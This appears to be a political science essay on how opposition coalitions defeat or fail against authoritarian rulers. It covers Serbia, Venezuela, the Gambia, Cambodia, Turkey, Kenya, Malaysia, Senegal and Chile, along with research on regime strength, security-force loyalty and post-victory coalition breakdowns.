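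Cevallos calls this a largely nonviolent revolution, but Way points out that young men with Molotov cocktails set fire to the parliament, and that Đinđić later said oppositions must show they are ready to fight back. Cevallos and Way agree that few people were hurt because the security forces did not fight. The armed men may have helped to deter the police, but they could also have started a gun battle if one commander had decided differently.

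Opposition leaders had reduced that risk by meeting senior police and army officers many times to ask them not to use force against peaceful crowds. Jennings writes that two important paramilitary units either supported the opposition or stayed neutral. *Serbia's Bulldozer Revolution Reconsidered* (2008) argues that deals with members of the security forces made the immediate handover possible but that people from the old regime later obstructed reform.

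### Better campaigns or weaker regimes?

Bunce and Wolchik's *Defeating Authoritarian Leaders in Postcommunist Countries* compares Serbia's election with ten others, using more than 200 interviews. The opposition also won in Slovakia in 1998, Croatia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. It failed in Armenia in 2003 and 2008, Azerbaijan in 2003 and 2005, and Belarus in 2006. The failures are useful for comparison because opposition parties in those countries had also formed coalitions, and large protests had followed rigged elections there too.

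*Defeating Dictators* (Bunce and Wolchik, 2010), an article on much the same research, concludes that the main difference between victories and failures was whether the opposition used a set of new and sophisticated campaign techniques, which made it more popular and better able to challenge the regime. The comparison is small, and the article and book classify the cases differently. The article counts five victories and six failures, while the book counts six victories and five failures. The interviewers also knew who had won, which may have made the losing campaigns look less sophisticated.

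Way thinks that the regimes' own strength mattered more. He notes that the size of the protests is a poor guide to which rulers fell:

| Protests | Approximate size | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia, 1996 | 100,000–200,000 | Stayed |
| Serbia, 1996–97 | Hundreds of thousands | Stayed |
| Georgia, 2003 | Tens of thousands | Fell |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2005 | 10,000 in the capital | Fell |

According to Way, a ruler was safer if the country had weak ties to the West and the regime had at least one of three strengths: a well-established ruling party, security forces that had won a major conflict, or control over most of the country's wealth. Armenia's forces had won a war against Azerbaijan and repeatedly put down protests. Georgia's had lost wars against separatists, and its interior minister later said the police had not been paid for three months. Serbia had lost four wars and was also behind on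 wages. Ukraine was in between. Its security forces were well paid and kept guarding government buildings, so the opposition had to occupy central Kyiv for three weeks.

Money made a similar difference. Viktor Yushchenko's 2004 campaign in Ukraine is thought to have had more than $100 million. Business owners gave most of this money, which bought tents, camp kitchens and thousands of video cameras for recording violations. In Belarus, by contrast, the state controlled about 80 percent of the economy, and most of the activists Way met were unemployed or made a living from small trade.

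Belarus in 2006 is Way's best example. The main opposition leaders united behind Alyaksandr Milinkevich, and they had a youth movement, foreign trainers and a tent camp. Way argues that they followed the model more closely than Kyrgyzstan's successful opposition had, yet President Alyaksandr Lukashenka was never in serious danger.

Bunce and Wolchik (2009), in *Debating the Color Revolutions*, accept that some regimes were more vulnerable than others but reply that even very weak ones often lasted for years. They argue that unity, voter registration, ambitious campaigns and monitoring persuaded people to vote for the opposition instead of staying at home, and that this decided close elections in Slovakia, Serbia and Ukraine. Serbia's election was close only in that Koštunica, who beat Milošević by more than 13 points, barely avoided a run-off. A slightly weaker campaign could have cost him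 the outright majority that the protesters were defending.

The reply does not fully answer Way, because a strong regime can prevent its opponents from using the model. Bunce and Wolchik's own case study *Azerbaijan's 2005 Parliamentary Elections* describes an opposition that was more united than before but could not campaign effectively because the government controlled broadcasting, oil revenue and most business. In *Democratization by Elections?* (2009), they counted fourteen serious attempts to remove postcommunist rulers through elections, of which eight succeeded. This count has the same selection problem as the figures on coalitions, since oppositions may have run good campaigns mainly against weak regimes.

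Later events give Way's theory mixed support. He described Moldova's governing Communists as the strongest ruling party in the former Soviet Union, but they lost power in 2009. He also considered Armenia and Belarus vulnerable because neither had a strong ruling party. Protests forced out Armenia's leader in 2018, but Lukashenka survived far larger ones in Belarus in 2020.

### What an election tells the police

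Both explanations can be applied to a police commander who has orders to shoot. Suppose obeying leaves the commander 10 points better off if the ruler survives, but 30 points worse off if the ruler falls. If q is the ruler's chance of survival, the commander gains by obeying when

10q > 30(1 − q)

which means that q has to be above 75 percent. If the ruler has stopped paying wages and the gain from obeying falls to 3, q has to be above about 91 percent. The weaknesses that Way describes make obedience less rewarding. The electoral model lowers q by showing commanders that the ruler has lost the vote and that large crowds are ready to defend the result.

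Pop-Eleches and Robertson argue in *Information, Elections, and Political Change* that people under authoritarian rule know little about how strong the ruler is, so a surprising election can make officials, soldiers and voters change sides. They write that in Serbia, important members of the elite began to defect only after the opposition presented its parallel count. But Way and Jennings describe divisions in the security forces before the election, so the count probably sped up a process that had already begun.

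Pop-Eleches and Robertson tested their argument on political changes around the world from 1992 to 2008. In a year without an election, a country had a 0.9 percent chance of rapidly becoming freer and a 2 percent chance of rapidly becoming less free. An election raised the chance of a rapid shift toward freedom by 2.2 percentage points and the chance of a rapid shift away from it by 1.1. Of the 788 elections in the data, 684 coincided with neither kind of rapid shift.

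Pop-Eleches and Robertson found that information favouring the opposition made both liberalization and a move towards harsher rule more likely. The estimated chance of liberalization was 2.7 percent when there were no published surveys and 6.3 percent when surveys showed support for the opposition. The chance of a move towards harsher rule rose from 1.2 to 3 percent. Both were also more likely at the first election that international observers attended. The study did not measure parallel counts, but a count that exposes a ruler's defeat could also make both more likely, since a frightened ruler may either leave or crack down.

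In Serbia, Vučić's government outlasted the recent protests but gave way after losing the election, which fits the idea that elections reveal something that crowds alone do not. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Serbia's student protests and the struggle for democracy* summarizes an article by Gresa Hasa and Lura Pollozhani, who attributed the government's survival during the protests to violence, the loyalty of its elite and support from Western partners.

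### How rulers adapted

Rulers studied these events too. Ukraine's President Kuchma examined Georgia's revolution carefully but still failed to install his chosen successor a year later. Other rulers had more time and stronger states. The Kremlin set up its own youth movement, Nashi, in 2005, and in 2016 President Putin put his former bodyguard in charge of a new National Guard responsible for controlling protests.

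Governments have also targeted the people who check the count. Golos, Russia's main independent monitoring group, was the first organization penalized under the country's 2012 foreign-agent law. In May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced its co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants, to five years in prison, and Golos closed two months later. During Zimbabwe's election in August 2023, police raided the offices where civic groups were preparing a parallel count, arrested about 40 people and seized their computers and phones. Georgia has obstructed its leading election monitor less visibly, by freezing its accounts.

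New ways of voting can make a parallel count almost impossible. Russia has spread voting over several days since 2020, so observers have to guard the ballot boxes overnight. In the 2021 parliamentary election, opposition candidates led in several Moscow districts until officials added the online votes, which had no paper ballots for observers to count.

Where polling stations still produce a paper record of the vote, phones have made a full tally much easier because volunteers can photograph the official result and send it in immediately. Venezuela's opposition collected and published most of the country's tally sheets this way in 2024, but President Nicolás Maduro stayed in office.

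## When the ruler refuses to go, or retaliates

President Nicolás Maduro stayed in office after losing Venezuela's 2024 election because the armed forces remained loyal to him. A ruler who loses an election has to weigh the dangers of leaving against those of holding on by force. After a narrow win, a ruler has to decide whether to let the same opponents run again.

### The price of leaving

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1971 that governments tolerate their opponents when suppressing them would cost more. A defeated ruler can make a similar comparison. Suppose that keeping power is worth 100 to the ruler, falling after a failed crackdown costs 60, and sanctions and other consequences of using force cost 10 either way. If m is the chance that the security forces obey, and G is the value of leaving peacefully, the ruler fights when

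100m − 60(1 − m) − 10 > G

A ruler who expects to go to prison after leaving office might put G, the value of leaving, at −40, and would then fight if m were above about 19 percent. If safe exile or a protected post raised G to 20, the ruler would fight only if m were above about 56 percent.

An opposition can therefore try to win over officers, or offer the ruler a safer way out. But a new government can break a promise of immunity. Pinochet had better protection than a promise in Chile, because he kept command of the army. Officers who have grown rich under the ruler or taken part in abuses may want guarantees too.

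### Venezuela's narrow loss and its blocked parliament

Hugo Chávez, who had governed Venezuela since 1999, died in March 2013. In the election that April, Nicolás Maduro, his chosen successor, officially beat Henrique Capriles by 50.6 percent to 49.1. Capriles was the joint candidate of the Democratic Unity Roundtable, a broad opposition coalition, and had lost to Chávez by almost 11 points six months earlier. He demanded a full recount, but the electoral council agreed only to a more limited audit. Early the next year, the government jailed another opposition leader, Leopoldo López, during a wave of protests.

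Even so, the coalition won the parliamentary election of December 2015. It took 112 of the 167 seats, just enough for the two-thirds majority it needed to start rewriting the constitution. Before the new members took their seats, the outgoing parliament appointed 13 judges to the Supreme Tribunal, the country's highest court. A week later the court suspended the election of three opposition members and one government member from the state of Amazonas, over alleged vote buying. The new parliament swore in the three opposition members anyway. The court then held the parliament in contempt and declared all of the parliament's acts void.

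In 2016 Venezuela's opposition tried to remove President Nicolás Maduro through a recall referendum, but the electoral council halted the process. The following year the government held elections for a constituent assembly. The opposition boycotted them, and the assembly took over the work of parliament. The opposition had won control of parliament, but Maduro still controlled the courts, the electoral council and the army.

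Most opposition parties boycotted Venezuela's 2018 presidential election. In January 2019 the head of parliament, Juan Guaidó, declared himself interim president, and more than 50 countries eventually recognized him. But very few senior military officers changed sides, so recognition abroad did not give him control of the government.

### The tally sheets of 2024

In June 2023 Venezuela's comptroller barred María Corina Machado from public office for 15 years. She won the opposition's primary in October anyway, and the Supreme Tribunal upheld the ban in January 2024. The authorities then prevented her first substitute, Corina Yoris, from registering, so the coalition entered Edmundo González, a little-known retired diplomat, to keep its place on the ballot. In April its parties agreed to keep him as their candidate. Manuel Rosales, a state governor who had registered separately, withdrew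 in his favour, and Machado campaigned for González around the country.

Venezuela's electronic voting machines print a tally sheet at each polling table when voting ends, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. On 28 July, opposition volunteers collected these sheets, in some places after officials had tried to withhold them, and the coalition posted them online. According to *The Venezuelan opposition moves past the 2024 elections*, the opposition tallied 83 percent of the sheets, which showed González with 67 percent of the vote and Maduro with 30 percent.

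The missing sheets could not have changed the winner. Even if every voter at those polling tables had chosen Maduro, González would still have won by about 56 percent to 42, assuming those tables had as many voters as the others. The remaining doubt was whether the available sheets were genuine. Officials called them forgeries, but the electoral council never published its own results by polling table, which anyone could have checked the sheets against. The council declared Maduro the winner with 52 percent, and the Supreme Tribunal confirmed this in August.

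Protests broke out the day after the vote. At least 22 people died in the crisis and the authorities jailed more than 2,000, according to New York Times figures cited by The Rio Times. Security forces went door to door detaining protesters and poll watchers in what the government called Operation Tun Tun ("Knock Knock"). The volunteers who had made the count possible were easy to identify because many had officially represented the opposition at their polling stations. González fled to Spain in September, and Machado went into hiding.

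The opposition had hoped that soldiers would refuse to defend a proven fraud, as Serbian units had in 2000. But Venezuela's generals had run ministries and state companies for years and had much to lose. Maduro also had little reason to leave, because American prosecutors had charged him with drug trafficking in 2020 and the United States was offering a reward for his arrest.

### Maduro's capture and the wait for an election

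American forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face those charges. At least 47 members of the Venezuelan security forces and 32 Cuban military personnel died in the operation, according to *Aftermath of US intervention*, a report by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). The Supreme Tribunal made Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, interim president. President Trump said Machado lacked the support to govern, and in March he recognized Rodríguez as president.

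The coalition did not remove Maduro, and its 2024 victory did not put González in office. Its tally sheets gave foreign governments strong grounds to reject Maduro's claim to the presidency, but Washington chose to work with the people who already controlled the state. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes the fear that replacing the whole government at once could have led to chaos and violence. It points to the politicized army and the armed groups known as *colectivos*, which Interior Minister Diosdado Cabello apparently controls.

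Rodríguez has since replaced the defence minister and several senior commanders. The new minister, Gustavo González López, once ran an intelligence service implicated in repression. The EUAA reports that parties and civic groups are working in public again and that more people are protesting. However, one expert it interviewed warned that the repressive apparatus remains intact.

The opposition had insisted for more than a year that the 2024 vote settled who should govern, but by March it was preparing for a new election. In June the government and politicians from the parliament elected in 2015 began talks backed by the United States, without Machado's party. In August the two sides agreed to renew the leadership of the judiciary, according to la diaria's *El gobierno y parte de la oposición venezolana acordaron renovar las autoridades* (2026). They had still not agreed on an electoral agenda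 when a fourth round began on 13 November, according to Confirmado's *Diálogo en Venezuela* (2026).

This arrangement could divide the opposition in the way Lust-Okar describes, because some of its politicians have a place in the talks that they could lose, while its most popular leader has no place in them. So far the opposition has not openly split. Machado returned from exile in October and offered to negotiate with Rodríguez, according to Euronews' *María Corina Machado seeks talks with Delcy Rodríguez after return from exile* (2026). The opposition coalition, now called the Unitary Platform, welcomed her back and called on everyone to join forces, as CNN Chile's *Oposición venezolana celebra regreso de Machado* reported.

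Venezuela still had no election date in early December. Machado wants a vote in 2027, while an American roadmap puts changes to the top court and the electoral council first, according to Martinez's *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). Rodríguez ruled out an early election in October, saying that a date was no measure of the "political horizon", according to Europa Press' *Rodríguez descarta convocar elecciones a corto plazo en Venezuela* (2026). Both women are nevertheless presenting their programmes as if a campaign had begun.

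Some delay is reasonable. CEBRI, a Brazilian research institute, reviews reforms that a fair vote would require, including an independent electoral council, registration of voters abroad, an audit of the voting machines and guarantees that the army will not interfere. But Rodríguez also has a strong reason to wait. A late November poll by AtlasIntel for Bloomberg found 54 percent support for Machado and 18 percent for Rodríguez. Two months after Maduro's capture, WOLA, a human rights organization in Washington, warned that the passage of time favours those who want to keep power through cosmetic changes.

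Morales-Arilla (2026) argues in *How Machado Can Steer Venezuela Toward Democracy* that the outcome depends on Trump and on whether Machado can make democracy the only attractive choice. In terms of the formula above, she must raise G for the people around Rodríguez while American pressure keeps the cost of repression high.

### How Jammeh left the Gambia

The Gambia's opposition also faced a ruler who refused to leave, but it took office within two months of the election. On 1 December 2016 its joint candidate, Adama Barrow, beat President Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled since a coup in 1994. The election had only one round, so Barrow could win with 43 percent of the vote, even though a third candidate took 17 percent. The electoral commission announced the result, and Jammeh conceded on television the next day.

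A week later Jammeh changed his mind and demanded a new election. By then the commission had corrected an error in its figures, cutting Barrow's lead from about nine points to less than four, and Jammeh gave the correction as his reason. But two days before his reversal, the Guardian had published an interview in which a senior coalition figure, Fatoumata Jallow-Tambajang, said the new government would prosecute him. Nobody outside his circle knows which mattered more, but the interview made leaving look more dangerous while he still commanded the army.

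The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent several presidents to persuade Jammeh to leave and threatened to use force. Barrow took the oath of office on 19 January 2017 at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and ECOWAS troops crossed the border that day. The Gambian army chief, who had earlier declared loyalty to Jammeh, said he would not order his men to fight. The troops paused for last-minute talks, and on 21 January Jammeh flew into exile. ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations promised in a declaration to protect his safety and his lawfully owned property.

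The coalition was essential to winning the election, but Jammeh left mainly because of regional pressure. That pressure made Gambian soldiers less likely to obey him, and the terms of exile made leaving safer. Conditions were also unusually favourable. The Gambia has a tiny army and Senegal surrounds it except on the coast, whereas Venezuela has a large army and had support from Cuba, Russia and China. The Gambian electoral commission had also declared the opposition the winner, so Barrow's allies abroad did not have to decide whose count to believe.

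### What follows a near-win

Samet's study of long-ruling leaders and parties finds that countries tended to become somewhat more democratic after the opposition did moderately well. But when the opposition came close to 50 percent of the vote and the ruler stayed in office, democracy declined sharply afterwards, according to CDDRL. Samet finds that the damage lasts into at least the medium term and grows over time.

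The links to repression and election fraud were weaker than the link to the overall decline. CDDRL suggests that rulers can protect themselves in other ways, such as reducing the number of contested seats or keeping opponents off state television. A general democracy score may also partly reflect experts' impressions of a country that has just had a bitter election.

Two problems make the pattern hard to interpret. First, a ruler who is losing support during an economic crisis may both do badly in an election and become more repressive, even if the result doesn't cause the repression. Second, researchers have to rely on official vote shares, and some oppositions recorded at 45 or 48 percent may really have won. If so, the crackdown followed a stolen election, which a ruler can hardly defend without repression.

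Venezuela fits Samet's argument only partly. The opposition nearly won in 2013 and was still able to win two years later, in an election with an accurate count. The government did the most to close off elections after that loss.

### Cambodia from 2013 to 2018

Samet's main case is Cambodia, where Hun Sen had been prime minister since 1985. The opposition was divided during the 2000s, and its strongest party won only 22 percent of the vote in 2008. In 2012 the two largest opposition parties merged to form the Cambodia National Rescue Party (CNRP). Hun Sen was confident enough to pardon its leader, Sam Rainsy, and let him return from exile shortly before the July 2013 election.

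The CNRP won about 45 percent of the vote and 55 of the 123 seats. It alleged fraud, refused to take up its seats and led months of protests until security forces violently broke them up. Hun Sen also made concessions, including a reform of the election commission, and the party entered parliament in 2014. In a study that ended in 2014, Cambodia would have looked like a country where a strong opposition had won reforms.

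The crackdown came in stages. In 2015 members of Hun Sen's bodyguard beat two opposition lawmakers outside parliament, and Rainsy, again facing prison, stayed abroad. The government then hired an outside survey firm, which found that the opposition had grown even more popular since 2013. In the local elections of June 2017 the CNRP won nearly 44 percent of the vote. That September police arrested its new leader, Kem Sokha, for treason, and in November the Supreme Court dissolved the party and banned 118 of its politicians for five years. The ruling party won all 125 seats in 2018 against small parties.

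The dissolution came more than four years after the near-win, and the opposition showed signs of strength twice in between. Hun Sen seems to have acted on what he expected in 2018 rather than on the 2013 result. The merger also made his task easier, because a single ruling could remove nearly the whole opposition. A looser coalition would have kept several legal parties, though a government with such obedient courts could probably have banned them too.

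### Turkey after the 2024 local elections

Turkey's government retaliated against the CHP, an opposition party that had won the 2024 local elections without a coalition. Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and the party's most likely challenger to President Erdoğan, went on trial for corruption in March 2026 with more than 400 other defendants.

On 18 November 2026 a court sentenced İmamoğlu to another two years and one month and imposed a new political ban, according to Reuters' *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor* (2026). Prosecutors had accused him and others of offering inducements to delegates at the 2023 congress where the CHP chose Özgür Özel as its leader. He was already appealing against bans from 2022 and 2025, so winning one appeal might not let him run. The National's *Istanbul mayor faces ban from politics in boost for Erdogan*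 (2026) reported that the latest sentence could help Erdoğan's supporters take control of the city.

Other mayors have lost their posts. Since June 2024 the interior ministry has replaced several mayors from the pro-Kurdish party with its own appointees, and in October that year it did the same in Esenyurt, a large Istanbul district held by the CHP. In July 2025 police detained the CHP mayors of Adana and Antalya, two of the country's biggest cities, in corruption investigations. Some mayors have joined the ruling party instead. The court in the congress case acquitted one of them, İzmir's mayor Cemil Tugay, along with two other defendants, according to Bianet's *CHP 38. Kurultay Davası* (2026). Other mayors under investigation may conclude that he was rewarded for changing sides, though the acquittal does not prove it.

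Before its defeat in 2024, the government had already used these methods to remove most of the pro-Kurdish mayors elected in 2019. After the defeat, it began to use them widely against the CHP, which now looked capable of winning a national election.

### Do coalitions provoke retaliation, or do strong results?

Turkey's CHP and Zimbabwe's Morgan Tsvangirai both suffered retaliation without a broad coalition behind them. Tsvangirai's supporters were attacked after he led the first round of the 2008 election. These cases suggest that rulers respond mainly to an opponent's strength. Coalitions matter because they often produce that strength, and a ruler who expects a coalition to do well may retaliate even earlier. Venezuela's authorities, for example, barred Machado before the 2023 primary made her the joint candidate.

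A better test would compare coalitions and single parties that won similar shares of the vote against similar rulers. If the coalitions suffered more afterwards, uniting would carry a risk of its own. Rulers might find an alliance between former enemies more alarming than one large party because they could no longer set opposition parties against each other.

Samet does not advise parties to stop forming coalitions. Suppose that uniting raises the chance of victory from 10 to 25 percent and the chance of a near-win from 10 to 30 percent. If victory is worth 100, an ordinary defeat 0 and a near-win −40, uniting is worth 25 − 12 = 13 and staying apart 10 − 4 = 6. Against a stronger ruler, uniting might raise the chance of victory only from 2 to 5 percent, but the chance of a near-win from 5 to 35 percent. Uniting would then be worth 5 − 14 = −9 and staying apart 2 − 2 = 0.

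Opposition leaders rarely know which of these situations they are in. Even Hun Sen, who had far more information than his opponents, misjudged the situation in 2013. Parties also cannot aim for a result strong enough to win concessions but too weak to frighten the ruler, because they do not control how many people vote for them.

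## What happens to the coalition after it wins

A coalition that wins escapes the old ruler's retaliation, but its members must then share power, and many of them agreed on little except removing the ruler. Before the vote, a junior partner could wreck the campaign by walking out, so the candidate had reason to be generous. Afterwards, the partner can only threaten to leave a government that may survive without it. The new president controls appointments and no court will enforce the pact, so the parties now face the commitment problem that made them hesitate to unite.

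A new president can also recruit politicians from the defeated party. They have lost the jobs and contracts that kept them loyal, and many will join the government in return for less than the original allies expect. Winners in Kenya, Malaysia, Serbia and the Gambia all came to rely on people from the side they had beaten.

### Kenya's memorandum

The partners in Kenya's NARC coalition agreed in October 2002 to divide the cabinet equally and make Raila Odinga prime minister. According to *Motståndskraft i konkurrensutsatta autokratier* (Wahman 2013), President Kibaki gave the most important ministries to members of his own ethnic group and dropped the plan for a prime minister. Creating the post required a constitutional change that would have reduced Kibaki's power.

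NARC had promised a new constitution within 100 days. In 2004 a national conference approved a draft with a strong prime minister, but Kibaki's allies walked out, and the government rewrote the text to keep most power with the president. When the new version went to a referendum in November 2005, Odinga's faction campaigned against it alongside KANU, the party it had left three years earlier. About 58 percent of voters rejected it. Kibaki dismissed his whole cabinet and left Odinga's faction out of the next one. The No campaigners named their new alliance the Orange Democratic Movement, after the orange that represented No on the ballot.

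Kibaki therefore had to run in 2007 without many of the voters who had elected him. Wahman reports that Kibaki appointed 19 of the 22 electoral commissioners himself, despite a cross-party agreement to consult parliament, and named five loyal judges two days before the vote. He had brought several KANU politicians into the government in 2004, and Uhuru Kenyatta, the KANU candidate he had beaten in 2002, supported his re-election.

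The commission declared that Kibaki had beaten Odinga by about 230,000 votes. International observers concluded that officials had manipulated the count. A disputed exit poll by the International Republican Institute put Odinga six points ahead, but an official inquiry later found that nobody could establish who had won. The violence that followed killed more than 1,100 people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes.

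Odinga became prime minister in April 2008, after the former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan mediated a settlement. Parliament wrote the post into the constitution, and only parliament could remove him. The 2002 memorandum had given him no such protection.

### Malaysia's undated succession

Mahathir Mohamad became Malaysia's prime minister in May 2018 although his party, Bersatu, had won only 13 of the coalition's 113 seats. Anwar Ibrahim's party had 47 and the DAP 42. The king pardoned Anwar within a week of the election, as the partners had planned, but they had never agreed on when Mahathir would hand over the premiership to him. People in the coalition often spoke of a handover after two years, while Mahathir gave several different answers.

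Bersatu had little to gain from the handover, which would have left it a small party under a prime minister from a much larger one. By early 2020 it had doubled its seats to 26, mostly by admitting defectors from UMNO. UMNO and the Islamist PAS had formed their own alliance and were telling Malay voters that the DAP controlled the government. The governing coalition was losing by-elections, so Bersatu's politicians also had reason to fear the next general election. Anwar's party was divided too, because his deputy, Azmin Ali, was a rival for the leadership.

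On 21 February 2020 the coalition's leaders agreed to let Mahathir choose the date of the handover. Two days later, allies of Azmin and of Bersatu's president, Muhyiddin Yassin, met politicians from UMNO and PAS at a hotel near Kuala Lumpur. Bersatu left the coalition on 24 February, as did Azmin and ten other members of Anwar's party. Mahathir resigned the same day, objecting to a government that included UMNO as a party. The king appointed Muhyiddin prime minister because he judged him the most likely to have a majority. UMNO had returned to government without another election, less than two years after losing power.

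A parliamentary system can protect junior partners, but in Malaysia it let one of them, Bersatu, bring down the government rather than honour the agreement that Anwar would become prime minister. A fixed date for the handover would have made a breach easier to prove, but Bersatu would still have had the same reasons to leave and might have left earlier. Anwar did not become prime minister until November 2022, with UMNO as a partner.

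### Serbia and the Gambia

The main leaders of Serbia's winning coalition each held high office. Vojislav Koštunica was president of Yugoslavia, and Zoran Đinđić became prime minister of Serbia in January 2001. But they quarrelled over how fast to break with the old regime. That June Đinđić's government sent Milošević to the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, despite an order from the federal constitutional court. Koštunica called the transfer unlawful and said nobody had told him about it. His party left the Serbian government in August.

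In March 2003, members of a criminal gang and a special police unit murdered Đinđić. The unit's former commander, who organized the killing, had promised Đinđić before the October 2000 uprising that his men would not attack the crowds. In 2004, Koštunica became prime minister of Serbia with the support of Milošević's Socialists.

In the Gambia, Adama Barrow had promised to lead a three-year transition but stayed for the full five years the constitution allowed. When protesters demanded in January 2020 that he keep his word, the government banned their movement. By then Barrow had founded his own party and dismissed his vice-president, Ousainou Darboe, who led Barrow's former party. Before the 2021 election, Barrow allied with the leaders of Yahya Jammeh's old party.

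Barrow won a third term on 5 December 2026, which will keep him in office until 2032. According to Reuters' *Gambia’s Barrow holds off six challengers to win third term as president* (2026), he received about 39 percent of the vote, Darboe just over 34 and Talib Ahmed Bensouda, a former mayor, just over 13. Had Darboe run as a joint candidate, he would have needed about 70 percent of Bensouda's supporters to win if the rest had chosen Barrow. There was no run-off because Jammeh had abolished it in 2001 for his own benefit, and the change helped Barrow, who had defeated him.

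Barrow has also promised to limit presidents to two terms. ABC News' *President Adama Barrow secures controversial third term in Gambia's election* (2026) reports that constitutional reforms failed in parliament in 2020 and 2025 and that he blames the opposition. But in 2020 some of his own supporters voted against the draft, which would have counted the term he was already serving toward the limit. Still, a coalition can break its promises without the country returning to dictatorship. The Gambia is much freer than it was under Jammeh. Observers described the election as peaceful, and Barrow's party said Bensouda had called to concede.

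### Senegal's president against his former prime minister

Bassirou Diomaye Faye and Ousmane Sonko both belonged to the Pastef party when Faye took Sonko's place on the ballot in 2024 and made him prime minister. Faye dismissed him and the rest of the government on 22 May 2026. Hours earlier, Sonko had told parliament that he disagreed with the president about the management of political funds, according to *Diomaye Faye limoge Ousmane Sonko et met fin au gouvernement* (2026). Kossonou reports in *Diomaye commente pour la première fois le limogeage de Sonko* that Faye first spoke publicly about the dismissal in September and acknowledged "persistent differences".

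Unlike Odinga in 2003, Sonko had a majority in parliament. The speaker of the National Assembly resigned two days after Sonko's dismissal, according to allAfrica's *Senegal's Assembly Speaker Resigns for Sonko to Take Over Amid Sack* (2026), and Sonko took over the post. Pastef's deputies then repeatedly rejected the government's revised budget for 2026. On 18 November they voted down the first part of the 2027 budget, according to Agence Afrique's *Le président sénégalais valide par décret le budget rectificatif 2026*. The next day Faye enacted the revised 2026 budget by decree, which Pastef leaders called unconstitutional.

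On 26 November Sonko challenged Faye to dissolve the Assembly. The constitution forbids dissolving it in its first two years, but that period had just ended. Faye replied three days later that he alone would decide, after considering what was best for the country, according to allAfrica's *La dissolution réclamée par Sonko ne se fait pas* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved in early December, and Sonko repeated his criticism of the decree in the New York Times, as Xalima's *Budget adopté par décret* (2026) reports.

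The president's former ally is now his main opponent, even though the two won as a single party and had no rival parties to satisfy. Winning that way therefore does not prevent such a split. It may even have made this one harder to resolve, because the party's voters elected one leader as president and gave the other's supporters control of the Assembly.

### Why new rulers keep old advantages

Broken pacts can also slow democratization. Wahman argues that new rulers who fear losing their partners will keep the unfair advantages they inherit. Suppose 56 percent of voters support a president's coalition, but 10 points of that would follow a junior partner if it left. Biased television and a friendly electoral commission add another 5 points. If the partner is sure to stay, the president can give up those advantages and still win. If it leaves, the president has only 46 percent and needs the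 advantages to reach 51 percent and win a two-way race. Keeping the advantages may also drive the partner away if it joined the coalition to get fairer institutions.

This reasoning applies only where the advantages come with the office. A president who follows a military ruler, for example, may be unable to use the army against opponents. The reasoning also does not apply where the old ruler lost because the advantages had already shrunk. Wahman argues that this happened in Mexico after privatization left the ruling party with fewer favours to distribute.

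Wahman tested the argument on competitive authoritarian regimes between 1990 and 2010, using the stability of the party system as a sign of how safe a new ruler would feel. He measured stability with the Pedersen index, which is half the sum of all the changes in parties' seat shares from one election to the next. If one party falls from 60 to 40 percent of the seats and another rises from 40 to 60, the index is 0.2. He left out the election year because a turnover alone tends to raise democracy scores.

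Turnovers again had no clear effect on average, but they were associated with improvement where the index was below 0.48. Above 0.48 the effect was indistinguishable from zero, though the estimate was negative above 0.77. The difference between stable and unstable party systems was not statistically significant, so the theory depends heavily on the case studies.

Ghana is the favourable case. The New Patriotic Party (NPP) won the presidency in 2000 as one established party, with little risk that a partner would desert it. Its government made parliamentary districts more equal in size, which did not hurt the party because the old boundaries had favoured its rival. But it also repealed media laws that it could have used against its critics and gave the electoral commission more independence. The defeated party remained strong enough to hold the government to account. In 2008 the NPP lost the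 presidency by less than half a percentage point and handed over power. It might have won if it had kept the advantages it gave up. However, further reform was easier than in Kenya because Ghana's 2000 election had already been fairly clean.

Kibaki fits the argument well, since he relied more on the old regime's methods after his coalition had shrunk. His broken promises lost him few core supporters, because Kenyans voted mainly by ethnic group and region. Senegal after 2000 fits the argument only in part. President Wade made Moustapha Niasse prime minister, as promised, but dismissed him within a year. He also recruited young marabouts, the Sufi religious leaders whose elders had once mobilized voters for the Socialists. Wade still lost office in 2012.

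A coalition that fears losing partners can still pass reforms. Slovakia's parties had little in common when they defeated Vladimír Mečiar in 1998, but their government gave the courts more independence and the opposition a place on parliamentary committees. The government needed progress towards joining the European Union to survive politically, and the EU required democratic reforms.

### Whether coalitions weaken parties

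A coalition may damage its members even if it keeps its promises. Resnick (2011), in *Are Electoral Coalitions Harmful for Democratic Consolidation in Africa?*, argues that parties never develop distinct policies or a loyal following if they keep joining alliances. Her data cover opposition coalitions since 2000 in Africa's electoral democracies. Coalitions had run in 14 of the 17 countries that met her criteria. They rarely beat the government, and came close only when the main opposition party took part. In many countries, parties that had belonged to coalitions accounted for a large share of the vote swings between elections.

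The swings do not prove that coalitions weakened the parties, since parties with few loyal voters have more reason to seek allies. Resnick also left out countries without free and fair elections, because opposition parties there often cannot develop a policy agenda. Her warning therefore applies more to how a coalition behaves after it has made elections fairer than to its decision to unite against an autocrat. Wahman similarly worries about foreign groups that help build coalitions, because a hurried alliance can blur the differences between parties and damage their organizations.

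### Why Chile's coalition lasted

Chile's Concertación governed from 1990 to 2010, and its parties kept their separate identities. Its first two presidents were Christian Democrats, and the next two were from the left. Most of its main parties had roots from before the dictatorship, and their leaders remembered that conflict between Christian Democrats and socialists had preceded the 1973 coup.

Their common enemy also remained powerful. Pinochet commanded the army until 1998, and unelected senators helped the right block constitutional reform until 2005. A party that left the coalition would have strengthened these opponents.

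The regime's own electoral law did much to hold the parties together. Each district elected two members of Congress, and a list won both seats only if it had more than twice the vote of the next list. A third list usually won nothing. The Communists, who ran outside the two main alliances, had no seats in Congress until they made a pact with the Concertación in 2009.

This law created a problem inside the coalition, because each list had two candidates in a district and usually only one of them won. The political scientists John Carey and Peter Siavelis describe how the coalition compensated strong candidates who risked running in difficult districts and lost. The president could give them a ministry or another government post. The promise of a post was credible because the coalition kept winning the presidency and needed good candidates again at the next election.

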